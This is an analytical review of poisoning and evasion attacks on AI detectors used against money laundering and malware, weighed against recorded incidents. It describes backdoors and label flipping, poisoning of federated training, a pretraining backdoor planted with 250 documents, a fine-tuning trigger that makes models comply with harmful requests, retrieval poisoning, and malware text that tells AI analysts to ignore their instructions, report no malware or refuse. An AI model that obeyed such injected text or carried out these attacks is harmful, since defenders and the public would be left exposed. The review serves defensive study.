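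In *A Comparative Analysis of Backdoor and Label-Flipping Attacks*, Fashoto, Olamijuwon and colleagues (2025) used real card payments from September 2013. They poisoned 5% of the fraudulent training examples and 15% of the legitimate ones, and compared random label flips, strategically chosen flips and a backdoor. Strategic flips did the most damage. They lowered the PR-AUC to 0.62 for AdaBoost, which trains a series of simple models, each on the mistakes of those before it. A random forest with a backdoor still scored 0.89.

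Fashoto and colleagues treat the score of 0.89 as a sign of robustness. That is right only if the test payments carried the trigger, since a successful backdoor leaves ordinary scores unchanged. The attack success rate would be a better measure. The amount of poison is also unrealistic, because few outsiders could alter 15% of a bank's legitimate payments. An insider with access to the labels could, but would not need to alter that many to protect one gang.

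A bank that buys a model from a supplier might test it on transactions it has kept back and reject it if the answers differ from those of a trusted version. *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks* (2023) studies how to plant a backdoor in a model of transaction sequences so that the model still passes this check. This kind of attack is closer to what a launderer would want than random flipping, but the paper covers transaction models in general, not laundering detection.

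### Clustering and repeated retraining

Some monitoring systems use clustering, which groups similar records without using labels. An analyst might use it to find accounts that behave like a known laundering network. An attacker could try to make the system merge that network with a group of ordinary businesses.

*Sonic* (Villani, Lazzaro and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack that disrupts clustering by shifting some records from one group towards another. Many clustering programs link records that lie close together, so a few records in the gap between two groups can join them. The attack tries many small alterations, keeps those that disrupt the grouping most, and combines them into new candidates. The experiments varied the share of altered records, mostly between 1 and 20%, and the groupings got worse as the alterations grew. On two of the image sets, changing many records slightly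 did more damage than changing a few records a lot. Poison designed for one clustering method often worked on others, though several methods were more resistant.

*Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) cites an earlier, more dramatic result on malware. Adding 5% poisoned samples as bridges between groups caused a program that had found 40 groups to put everything into one. An analyst would notice that immediately, so the attack would sabotage the program without concealing anything. A launderer would prefer to merge two groups and leave the others intact.

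Neither attack used financial data. Villani and colleagues tested theirs on images of digits, clothes and objects, and on messages from online discussion groups. Zeng and colleagues suggest that it would transfer to groups of suspicious accounts, but they argue by analogy. An image can be moved towards another group by changing pixel values, whereas moving an account requires exchanging payments with real partners, which also changes the partners' records.

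The gradual retraining experiment described earlier, in which the error rate reached 30% after fifteen rounds, also used artificial points with two features each, not financial data. The error rate was only 0.21% after five rounds, so a bank that checked its detector in the early months would have seen almost nothing wrong. With only two features, a few added points can move the boundary between classes in an obvious direction. A payment model with hundreds of features and millions of examples might drift much more slowly, or only for certain kinds of payment.

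### Models that several banks train together

Federated learning lets banks train one detector together without exchanging customers' records, which could help them find laundering schemes that cross several banks. A central server sends the current model to each bank. Each bank trains it on its own data and returns only the changes to the parameters, and the server averages them. With *K* banks and a change Δₖ from bank *k*, the new parameters are

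θ′ = θ + (1/*K*) Σ Δₖ

The server has no access to the data behind an update, so one dishonest participant can send any change. Suppose nine of ten banks send an increase of 0.1 for a parameter, and the tenth sends −1.9. The average is −0.1, so the parameter moves in the wrong direction for everyone. This attack is called model poisoning, and it doesn't require corrupt training examples.

An update nineteen times larger than the others is easy to spot, so attackers make theirs less conspicuous. Zeng and colleagues describe an attack that uses small false updates, all pushing the model in the same direction, round after round. Together, these updates reduced the accuracy of models on five standard data sets to the level of guessing. Another attack copies statistical properties of honest updates, such as the proportion of positive and negative changes, and succeeded 98% of the time against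 one filter. Servers can use several such filters instead of a plain average, but the attacks got past many of them.

Most of these experiments used images, which are a poor guide to payment data. One exception used credit data split among participants who held different facts about the same customers, with only one holding the labels. The attacker, a participant without labels, inferred them from the training signals it received and planted a backdoor. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, while the model's ordinary performance held steady. The result is relevant to banks because the attacker had so little information, but it may not apply to laundering, because a loan decision concerns one applicant and laundering involves a network of accounts. Zeng and colleagues warn that a corrupt bank could create a "safe passage" for one type of laundering, but they report no experiment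 testing this.

A launderer would need to control a participating bank, bribe someone who runs its training or break into its systems. This is harder than making payments, but it would let an attacker reach every participant's detector at once. An honest bank could also cause harm. If its investigators consistently miss one laundering method, its updates will train the other banks' detectors to miss it too.

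Banks can cooperate without training a shared model. In the system that Tian and colleagues tested, each of two institutions lists, for every account, the payments that carry its money to or from the other institution. If two accounts at different institutions have nearly the same list, they may be the two ends of one laundering scheme. The institutions exchange compressed fingerprints of the lists instead of the lists themselves. A dishonest participant could omit or invent payments, but this would distort only the searches that used the false data, without leaving a lasting error in a model.

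### Laundering that nobody reports

A detector can also corrupt its own training data. If it misses a laundering payment and nobody else reports it, the bank's records show the payment as legitimate. The next version is trained on those records, so it is more likely to miss similar payments. This can happen without anyone tampering with the data, although a launderer who evades the detector benefits from it.

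Suppose that in each training period 100 payments look identical to the detector, and 60 of them are laundering. The alert threshold is 0.40. Investigators review all 100 and recognise 42 of the 60 as laundering, so the retrained model gives such payments a score of 0.42 and still flags them. If a corrupt investigator closes four of those 42 alerts without reporting them, the score drops to 0.38 and the next model raises no alerts on these payments. Nobody reviews them, so the following training set records all 100 as legitimate, and the score falls to zero. If the bank also keeps the previous period's data, the score is 0.19, still below the threshold. In either case, the pattern stays undetected even if the investigator mislabels no more payments.

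More generally, if a share *q* of the payments is laundering and investigators recognise a share *c* of it, the alerts continue only while *qc* is above the threshold. The further a pattern is above the threshold, the more mistakes it takes to stop the alerts, and a few can be enough for a pattern just above it. Launderers can't easily tell which patterns are close to the threshold, and researchers have only begun to test whether launderers know banks' alert thresholds.

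Real detectors would not follow this loop exactly. What they learn from one payment affects how they score similar ones, so the score could stay up if investigators still recognise a related pattern. Hand-written rules may flag some of the payments regardless of the model. A police inquiry, another bank's report or a routine check of payments that raised no alert can also correct the labels. The loop is most dangerous where the detector's own alerts are almost the only source of labels.

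A poisoned detector's mistakes are more likely to go unnoticed in laundering than in card fraud. Cardholders usually complain about payments they did not make, so the bank learns about fraud that its detector missed. Laundering seldom has a victim who can see the transaction. Experiments on card fraud may therefore underestimate how long a poisoned laundering detector would stay wrong.

This concern rests mostly on reasoning. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Altman and colleagues measured what happens when a bank retrains repeatedly on labels that omit undetected laundering. *Cyber-Financial Contagion* (2026), which models how an attack on an AI supplier could spread through banks, argues that worse ranking of alerts causes no immediate loss but lets laundering methods go undetected for longer, though it does not measure the delay. Researchers could test this on IBM's data by hiding the labels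 of laundering payments the detector missed before each retraining, then using the true labels to measure how much recall it lost.

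## Experiments on language models and other pretrained models

The detectors described so far turn a payment or a file into numbers and return a score. A language model reads text and writes an answer, so an attacker can mislead it with words. If the model is used to search SAR narratives or summarise malware, a false statement or hidden instruction in that material can change its answer without any retraining.

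The effect depends on where the attacker's text ends up. Poisoned training text alters the model's parameters, so it affects everyone who uses the model until the developer retrains or replaces it. A false document in a searchable store affects only the answers that draw on it, until staff delete it. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in the item the model is examining. These instructions affect only the analysis of that item. Prompt injection is a form of evasion, because it leaves the model and its stored data unchanged.

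### How many documents it takes

Developers first train a large language model on huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web. Earlier studies of this stage, called pretraining, assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%, which for a large model is more than anyone could realistically plant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a small, fixed number of documents would be enough to poison a model. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute or the Alan Turing Institute.

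The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models got more text, usually about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The backdoor counted as working if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

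Models of every size learned the backdoor from 250 poisoned documents, but none learned it from 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, roughly the length of three or four novels, and made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. For these language models, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, as in Manoj and Blum's theory. The experiments on malware detectors had left open which of the two matters more.

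Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with other behaviours. In one test, a trigger made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. At poisoning rates from 0.1 to 5%, success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also poisoned fine-tuning, in which developers adjust a trained model with a smaller set of examples. In those tests, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests that it normally refused. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. This attack is closer to what a criminal would want than one that produces gibberish, because the trigger reverses a decision.

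Gibberish was convenient to study because the researchers could measure it in a raw model, but an analyst using an assistant would notice it immediately. Anthropic limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". The team did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, but they cite an earlier study in which gibberish backdoors survived in models of up to 7 billion parameters. In their own language-switching test, more training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

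Later work suggests that some kinds of poison fade considerably. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment in which posts in public discussions favoured one name over another. When the posts made up 0.1% of the training tokens, a model with 65 million parameters chose the favoured name 74% of the time, compared with 55% for a clean model. Training the model to follow instructions shrank the gap from 19 percentage points to 7. Models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15% of the effect. These models were small, and the posts changed a general preference instead of planting a trigger. A backdoor might last longer, since instruction training would rarely include its trigger.

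*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on its size and on how far training has progressed. Its experiments measured how much random or foreign-language text harmed performance on clean text, whereas the 250-document result is about whether a trigger worked, so the two don't contradict each other.

### A poisoned alert classifier

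An attacker could also poison a language model fine-tuned for security work. Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, imagine a security team that downloads such a model because it does well on a benchmark. They created 1,000 simple alerts, 15% of them malicious, and added 100 malicious alerts from one user, all labeled "benign". They then fine-tuned two open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, on this data.

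Both poisoned models dismissed every malicious alert from that user in the test. Versions trained on clean data dismissed 20% (Llama) and 71% (Qwen) of them, so the poison had less effect on Qwen than the 100% dismissal rate alone suggests.

The models probably didn't learn to trust this user in particular. Both had an accuracy of 82.7%, about what a model would get by calling every alert benign. Before fine-tuning, Qwen had scored 17.3%. The two figures add up to exactly 100%, which would fit a model that first called everything malicious and later called everything benign. Karlsen and Eilertsen don't report how the poisoned models handled malicious alerts from other users, which would show whether the effect was specific to this one. If the models called those benign too, the attack caused a general failure to detect malicious alerts, which a team would find by measuring recall, rather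 than a hidden backdoor. The poisoning rate was about 9%, and the alerts were synthetic and identical in structure.

### False documents in a searchable store

Many assistants draw on stored documents as well as what they learned in training. A search program finds the passages that best match the user's question, and the language model writes an answer from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). FinChat, which is meant to answer questions using FinCEN's reports, probably works similarly.

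*ToxicRAG* (2026) explains that a false document changes an answer only if the search returns it and the model then bases its answer on it rather than on the other passages. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that an attack called PoisonedRAG succeeded more than 90% of the time with five false documents for each question. A large document store offers little protection, because if the search returns five passages and all five are false, it makes no difference whether the store holds a thousand genuine documents or 29 million.

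The attacker in these experiments picks a question in advance and writes documents to suit it. An analyst might ask something else, or word the question differently enough for the search to return other passages. ToxicRAG's retrieval measure counts a hit when the search returns any planted document, even one written for a different question, so it can overstate how often the search returns the document written for the question asked.

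Research closer to finance and security uses material that outsiders can publish. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) reports that a single fake news article changes the forecasts of systems built on language models. *AuthRank* (2025) examines threat-intelligence reports, which describe attackers' methods and infrastructure. Language models now extract indicators from these reports, such as the addresses of malicious servers, and pass them to other security tools. A convincing fake report could therefore lead an organisation to misconfigure an important service, and the same error could reach many organisations because they share these reports. *AuthRank* proposes scoring the credibility of each source, because a model that assesses only how well a passage matches the question gives a known security company no more weight than an unknown source.

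It is unconfirmed whether anyone has published a similar experiment on the narratives in suspicious activity reports (SARs). Researchers could run one without real SARs by writing a few thousand fictional narratives, adding false ones about selected firms, and measuring how often analysts using an AI assistant that draws on them reach the wrong conclusion. Most existing studies measure only the model's answers, not the conclusions analysts reach from them.

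### Malware that addresses the AI analyst

Malware authors have begun to include text intended for AI models in their files. Security companies increasingly extract the text from a suspicious file and give it to a language model, which summarises the file or classifies it as malicious or benign. The model receives the attacker's text together with the analyst's question, and may treat the attacker's text as instructions.

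Some of this text is meant to reassure the model. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, traces it to FRUITSHELL, a script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. A comment addressed to AI tools states that the script only generates prime numbers. The comment has no effect when the script runs. Over the next 15 months, Fetterman's team at the security company Cisco Talos found the comment copied word for word in nine other scripts, by at least four different actors.

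Skynet, an early malware sample that appeared in June 2025, contained text instructing the AI model analyzing it to forget its instructions and report that it had found no malware. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) reports that two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, did not follow the text when tested on the sample and continued their analysis. The program looked unfinished, so it may have been an experiment.

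More recent malware samples are designed to stop a model from finishing its analysis. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes a script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine. The script included a request for help with building a nuclear weapon, apparently to make an AI scanner refuse to read any further. ESET also describes a software package that repeated one phrase tens of thousands of times before its malicious code, to use up the amount of text a model can take in.

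SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) analyses a program for Apple computers that contains 38 fake system messages about expired sessions, full disks and failed operations. The messages imitate the format an analysis tool might use to pass data to its model, to make the model treat its own session as broken. SentinelLABS links the program to North Korea with high confidence but reports no test of whether the messages work. In June 2026, the antivirus engines on VirusTotal that inspect files without running them did not detect the program. This is weak evidence that the messages work, because those engines could have missed the file for many other reasons.

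The best measure of success comes from Cisco Talos, where Fetterman examined 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The best techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. The text has to be readable for the model to act on it, so a filter can look for it. A criminal loses almost nothing by adding a few sentences that work a third of the time, so the technique will probably spread anyway. It is unconfirmed whether such text has ever let malware through a real organisation's defences.

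A refusal is less dangerous than a false verdict of "harmless", as long as the operator treats the refusal as a warning. Software can send a human reviewer every file that the model refuses to analyze or fails to finish. If the software skips those files instead, an attacker gains as much from a refusal as from a verdict of "harmless".

### Models that consult example rows

Pretraining is also spreading to tables of numbers, which fraud and network detectors usually take as input. Developers train a tabular foundation model on many different tables. An agency can then give the model a few thousand labelled rows as examples, and it uses them to classify new rows without further training. This would suit an agency with few confirmed cases, but the examples are the model's only information about the task, so anyone who can change them can change its next classification.

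In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) tested two such models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, on two public collections that each mix benign and malicious network traffic. One collection, N-BaIoT, comes from internet-connected devices. Each model used 2,000 example rows, half of them malicious, to classify 1,000 others. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Attack and measure | Data | TabPFN-2.5 | TabICL |
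|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping at 20%, accuracy | CIC-IDS2017 | 98.9% | 88.2% |
| Label flipping at 20%, accuracy | N-BaIoT | 99.6% | 86.9% |
| Backdoor in 10 of 2,000 rows, attack success rate | CIC-IDS2017 | 95.9% | 99.7% |
| Backdoor in 10 of 2,000 rows, attack success rate | N-BaIoT | 100% | 99.7% |

In the label-flipping test, the attacker relabelled malicious rows as benign. On CIC-IDS2017, accuracy stayed above 99% for both models with a tenth of the labels flipped. With a fifth flipped, only TabICL's accuracy fell much. Its results varied a lot between runs. Accuracy understates the damage. If half the test rows were malicious and every error was a missed attack, an accuracy of 88.2% would mean that about 24% of attacks were missed.

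The backdoor needed far fewer changes. After Nassiri and colleagues added a trigger to 10 rows and labelled them benign, the models classified nearly all malicious traffic with the same trigger as benign. Accuracy on ordinary traffic stayed above 99% even when they poisoned 20% of the rows.

However, the main trigger used values far outside the normal range, which the filters in the malware experiments found most easily. The attacker also needed to set false labels. When Nassiri and colleagues limited the attacker to choosing among genuine, correctly labelled rows, filling up to 20% of the examples with rows that resembled the opposite class did no consistent harm. They warn that other ways of choosing rows might work better.

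The experiments also included XGBoost, a conventional tree-based model, and the backdoor never worked on it. XGBoost was trained on clean rows in that test, so the result doesn't show that conventional models are safer. The traffic data was also easy to classify, with all the models scoring above 99% before any attack. Laundering is much harder to recognise, and its labels are less reliable.

No agency is confirmed to use a tabular foundation model to detect laundering or malware. An agency that did would have an advantage in defending it, because staff can check 2,000 rows by hand and replace a bad one without any retraining.

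### Named filers and human checks

A SAR store is much harder to poison than the web or a threat feed. Every report comes from an identified institution, so FinCEN can trace a false one and examine the filer's other reports. A bank employee writes the narrative, and a launderer's words enter it only if the employee repeats them. Filing five false reports about a firm, to match the five poisoned texts per question in the PoisonedRAG experiments, would also draw attention to the firm, which its owners want to avoid. A corrupt filer might gain more from false reports about somebody else.

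When a tool can act on its own, prompt injection is a greater concern than false documents. Zeng and colleagues warn that hidden characters in the text given to a financial assistant can lead it to disclose information or take actions its user never asked for. An assistant that can only search and summarise has fewer ways to do harm than one that can also send messages or change records.

An analyst can check a wrong answer against the original reports but may not notice what the assistant leaves out, which is also a problem with CISA's anomaly detector. Someone who asks about the import firm and gets a summary of one SAR may never learn that the second bank filed another.

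Identifying the sender does little to protect a malware tool, because an honest agency may submit a sample written entirely by a criminal. It is unclear from CISA's descriptions whether its planned malware tool uses a language model. If it does, the Cisco Talos results apply to it fairly directly, although CISA's analysts are supposed to use the tool as one of several. The risk would be greater if the model decided which samples analysts examined first, because a dangerous file wrongly labeled harmless could go to the bottom of the queue.

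Neither safeguard protects against poison that entered a commercial model during pretraining, before the agency bought it. The 250-document result suggests that such an attack is easier than researchers used to think. But an attacker who wanted to protect one laundering scheme would have to plant the documents long in advance, choose a behaviour that would survive the developer's later training, and get the trigger into a report that a bank employee writes.

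## Recorded incidents and what practitioners expect

There is no confirmed case of anyone poisoning a government detector of money laundering or malware. The closest recorded cases involve a file-sharing platform for malware research, a group of antivirus companies, a spam filter and a chatbot. In interviews, companies and agencies have often named poisoning as the attack they fear most, but the successful attacks that banks describe are mostly simpler.

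### What a public catalogue contains

MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American non-profit MITRE, labels each case an "exercise" or an "incident". Eleven of its first 15 cases are exercises, in which researchers or companies tested a system. Two of the four incidents involve poisoning. One concerns ransomware samples uploaded to VirusTotal, and the other concerns Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. In March 2016, users coordinated to send Tay abusive messages, and it began to write similar ones. Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours.

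The remaining two incidents were closer to government. Clearview AI sells face recognition that police forces use. In 2020, an outside researcher found that anyone could register for an account on its private code repository, which held working credentials and keys to stored video. According to ATLAS, someone with access to training data could make the deployed model misclassify whatever they chose. The entry does not report that anyone did so, so it is evidence only of an opportunity for an attack.

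In the other case, criminals did attack a government AI system for money, but they used evasion rather than poisoning. Starting in 2018, two people hijacked the camera feed to deceive the face recognition service of Shanghai's tax office, then sent invoices from a shell company through the tax system. The scheme brought in $77 million.

### Altered ransomware on VirusTotal

The VirusTotal case began when researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Somebody had uploaded many samples of it in a short time. The samples shared 74 to 98% of their code and had all been compiled at the same moment. The researchers concluded that the uploader had produced the variants from one original file with a program that rewrites code.

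Some of the variants would not run. An early version of the ATLAS entry states that most would not, that several antivirus vendors still began to classify them as ransomware, and that the variants poisoned the data used to train models to recognise the family.

ATLAS classes this as an incident but dates it only to 2020, names no culprit and cites no published report. The entry does not compare any vendor's detector before and after the uploads, so the claim of poisoning is based only on the files having entered the data. The motive is also unclear. A ransomware gang wants its files labelled "benign", but these broken files were labelled "malicious". The uploader may have been testing the rewriting program. A model trained on the files might raise false alarms about harmless files with similar features, or it might hardly change. The case is good evidence that a stranger can get a batch of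 manufactured files into shared data with a misleading label, which is the first step of several laboratory attacks.

### The accusation against Kaspersky

In a more serious allegation, two former employees accused the Moscow antivirus company Kaspersky Lab of tricking competitors' products into classifying harmless files as malicious, Reuters reported in *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals* (Menn, 2015). The alleged targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast, and some products reportedly deleted or disabled important files on customers' computers. Dark Reading's *Reuters: Kaspersky Denies Sabotaging Competitors' AV* adds that the campaign allegedly peaked between 2009 and 2013.

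Kaspersky Lab (2015) replied that it had "never conducted any secret campaign to trick competitors into generating false positives". On his blog, its chief executive, Eugene Kaspersky, called the accusations nonsense but agreed that a coordinated attack on the industry in 2012 and 2013 had badly affected his company. The head of Dr.Web, Kaspersky's main Russian competitor, later told Krebs on Security (2015) that both companies had experimented with ways to expose vendors that blindly accepted malware intelligence from rivals.

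The attacker's identity is therefore still disputed, since the accusation rests on anonymous witnesses and the company denies it. There is less disagreement about the weakness, which was that some vendors copied each other's verdicts without checking them. The false verdicts may not have entered a machine learning model's training data, since vendors could have copied them straight into a list of known malware. But training a model on other vendors' verdicts requires the same trust as copying them into a list, and Lan, Demetrio and colleagues have since designed an attack that makes antivirus engines mislabel harmless files in order to poison the models trained on those labels.

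A spam filter that learns from user reports is even more exposed, because it lets outsiders assign labels directly. Spammers have reportedly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by marking large amounts of spam as legitimate. Neither the number of attempts nor their effect on the filter has been confirmed. Launderers cannot assign labels directly, because bank staff and the authorities do that.

### Why poisoning could go unreported

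The VirusTotal, Kaspersky and Tay cases became public because their effects were visible. McAfee saw a jump in ransomware reports, customers lost files, and a chatbot insulted people. A backdoor that lets one gang's files through would produce no such sign until somebody investigated a successful attack and asked why the detector had missed it. Even then, investigators would probably suspect ordinary evasion first.

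The lack of confirmed cases is stronger evidence that poisoning is rare if agencies would usually notice and disclose it. Suppose attackers had poisoned ten government detectors, each agency had a 10% chance of noticing, and agencies published a tenth of the cases they noticed. Each case would have a 1% chance of becoming public, and the chance that none did would be 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. If agencies noticed half of the cases and published half of those, that chance would fall to about 6%.

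The first set of numbers is probably closer to the truth. In *The AI Threat to Fraud Detection*, an essay for the Program Integrity Alliance, Miller writes that most government agencies do not test their fraud models for backdoors. Miller cites no survey, but the claim is consistent with the gaps GAO found in agencies' knowledge of their own AI. An agency that found a poisoned model would also have reason to keep quiet, since publishing the case could show other attackers where to look.

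The lack of confirmed cases is reasonable evidence that poisoning is not a common criminal technique. Investigators seize messages and get testimony from cooperating witnesses, which can reveal a method even if no victim ever tested for it. If gangs routinely poisoned detectors, it would probably have come up in a prosecution. But the lack of cases is very weak evidence that poisoning has never happened, and weaker still for states, because their operations seldom end in court.

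### Do launderers know the alert thresholds?

Launderers adapt to rules they can read. By the mid-1980s, criminals in the United States were splitting their cash deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit, a practice called structuring or smurfing, which Congress outlawed in 1986. But banks keep their own alert thresholds secret. Poisoning a detector would require knowing much more about a bank's system than its thresholds, so it is useful to ask whether launderers know even those.

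Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer (2025), in *Searching for Smurfs*, tested this on real payments. If launderers knew a threshold and split payments to avoid it, there would be too many transactions just below it and too few just above. The test sorts transactions into bands by size, estimates how many each band would hold if nobody were avoiding the threshold, and adds up the differences:

ζ = Σ (*nᵢ* − *n̂ᵢ*) over bands just below + Σ (*n̂ᵢ* − *nᵢ*) over bands just above

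Here *nᵢ* is the actual share of transactions in band *i*, and *n̂ᵢ* is the expected share, taken from a smooth curve fitted to the bands further from the threshold. Suppose the curve predicts 8% of transactions in the band below the threshold and 7% in the band above, but the bank records 8.6% and 6.7%. Then ζ is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 percentage points, which would suggest smurfing if it were too large to be due to chance.

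The data came from Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients, where one of the three researchers worked. It covered about 50,000 records of one kind of transaction and about 250,000 of another, all from 2019. The estimates of ζ at the real thresholds ranged from −3.2% to 0.12%. Only one was positive, and it narrowly failed to count as a sign of smurfing because its lower confidence limit was −0.01%.

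The bank later abolished one of the two thresholds, which allowed a second test. If launderers had been avoiding it, payment sizes should have changed once it was gone. Jensen and colleagues compared the last month before the change with the same month a year later and found no significant difference (*p* = 0.26). Comparisons over more than two months did show differences, but those periods included a Covid-19 lockdown, which the researchers consider the likelier cause.

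The result is evidence only against widespread smurfing. In simulations with 50,000 transactions, the method found nothing when launderers had split 49 payments, so a single careful gang could have gone unnoticed. Crime does not explain the estimate of −3.2%, which suggests that the fitted curve did not match the real data very well. That mismatch could also have hidden a small positive effect. The test also assumes that launderers keep payments close to the threshold to save effort, so it would miss someone who knew the limit and stayed far below it.

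For poisoning, the study is indirect evidence that launderers at one bank lacked or did not use even simple inside knowledge, but it does not rule out leaks elsewhere. Jensen and colleagues cite several cases of bank employees helping launderers, including a Wells Fargo banker who pleaded guilty and staff at Danske Bank's Estonian branch.

### What practitioners fear and what they have seen

*Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports a Microsoft team's interviews with 28 organisations, including ten cybersecurity companies, four government bodies and two banks. When the organisations were asked which attack on machine learning would affect them most, poisoning came first with ten votes and model theft second with six. Backdoors, listed separately from poisoning, got four votes, and evasion with altered inputs got two. The votes for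 all attacks add up to 29, although each organisation could choose only one, so at least one figure is slightly wrong.

These answers measure feared damage rather than experience, because the question was about the effect of an attack, not its likelihood. Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning ranked so high partly because people remembered Tay. One security analyst said attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic" compared with the real problems of malware and targeted phishing emails. Only six organisations were ready to assign staff to the subject.

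The interviews also help to explain the lack of reports. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems, and security engineers mostly could not detect or respond to attacks on models. The three organisations that gave no usable answer were all government bodies, so only one of the study's four government participants gave one.

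*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) used an anonymous questionnaire to ask practitioners about real attacks. Some reported evasion and poisoning, though less often than ordinary security incidents. This is the most direct survey evidence that poisoning happens outside laboratories. But respondents judged for themselves whether they had been attacked, and data corrupted by mistake can look much like deliberate poisoning.

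The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity Risks in the Financial Services Sector* (2024) draws on 42 interviews from late 2023 with financial institutions, technology firms, data providers and companies that sell anti-fraud and AML services. Most of the financial institutions said some attackers might have experimented with attacks on AI, but most successful attacks so far had relied on deceiving people or faking identities. Only a few institutions had begun to examine attacks unique to AI. Treasury warns that the interviews record perceptions and are not an authoritative assessment of how firms use AI.

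The same interviews suggest that poisoned data could spread more easily through cybersecurity products than through fraud detectors. Institutions increasingly share anonymised security data with vendors, which use it to improve anomaly detectors for all their customers. They share much less data about fraud, and large firms often train models on their own records, so a false label in one bank's fraud data would usually affect only that bank. Some institutions also said that their vendors relied on AI from other vendors, which makes it harder to find out where training data came from.

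### Whether poisoning is worth the effort

Miller and Hershkovitz both think governments are underestimating the threat. Miller imagines a fraud network finding out that a state unemployment agency will train a detector on two years of past claims. During those years, the network files many false claims that look ordinary. The agency records them as legitimate, and the new detector learns to accept similar ones.

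This could happen, but Miller names no case in which it has. The network in the example already gets false claims paid, so poisoning the new detector helps it only if the detector would otherwise have caught those claims. Miller has stronger evidence of evasion. Fraud investigators described networks that send in hundreds of scripted applications, switch to call centres when the online ones fail, and adjust their answers until something works. The law requires agencies to explain in denial letters why a claim failed, which helps the networks adjust. Launderers get no such letters, because SARs are secret.

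Hershkovitz writes that poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" and advises agencies to assume that some poisoning will occur. The memorandum cites four cases, none of which involves a system for detecting money laundering or malware. Two were research demonstrations, one on web-scale data sets and the other on doses of the drug warfarin. The other two are Microsoft's chatbot Tay and the Pravda network, a Russian-linked group of websites that publishes manipulated material where language models may pick it up. Both show that hostile groups try to influence models that learn from public material, but a bank's payment records are not public.

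Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers use simple tactics. A gradient shows how to change each feature of an input to move a model's score the most, and calculating it normally requires access to the model or a copy. The team searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident that involved calculating gradients.

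The researchers then examined data from a security company's working detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. Among the rest, the researchers found criminals using tricks known for decades, such as altered company logos. According to MITRE ATLAS, pages with altered logos got past the model that looked for imitated brands, but other parts of the system still flagged them.

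The evidence from Apruzzese and colleagues concerns evasion, and poisoning does not need gradients. The VirusTotal uploader needed only a program that rewrites code, and a bribed investigator would just have to close an alert. In their 2023 conference slides, Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot yet prove their main claim even for evasion. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the claim for network intrusion detectors but cites them as its source, so it adds no separate evidence about what attackers do.

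Their economic argument applies to poisoning more directly. An attacker wants money or access, not to defeat a model, and will choose the cheapest way to get it. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) makes a similar objection to many of the "real-world" attacks in the literature, including ones in ATLAS. Some would have achieved nothing useful for a criminal with realistic motives. Academics carried out others, and it is unclear who else would want to.

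Researchers have done little to measure the money and work that attacks on machine learning require. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on such attacks among 1,549 at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave any cost in dollars, and none counted the human work. Researchers usually count the queries an attacker sends to the model instead, which can be misleading. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, but the third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last.

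### Poisoning compared with simpler crimes

Without measured costs, the comparison between poisoning and its alternatives is a matter of judgement.

| Method | What the criminal needs | Delay before it helps | How the criminal learns whether it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | An altered program, or payments rearranged to look normal | Hours to weeks | A ransomware author can test a copy of the product, but a launderer has to wait and see |
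| Stolen credentials | A password that someone has sold or been tricked into revealing | Short | The login succeeds or fails |
| Disabled security software | Control of the computer, usually with administrator rights | Minutes, once inside | The software stops running |
| Bribed insider | Money, and someone who will not talk | Weeks or months to recruit | The insider reports back |
| Poisoning | Many files, or control over some labels | At least until the next retraining | A ransomware author can test the updated product, but a launderer can hardly test anything |

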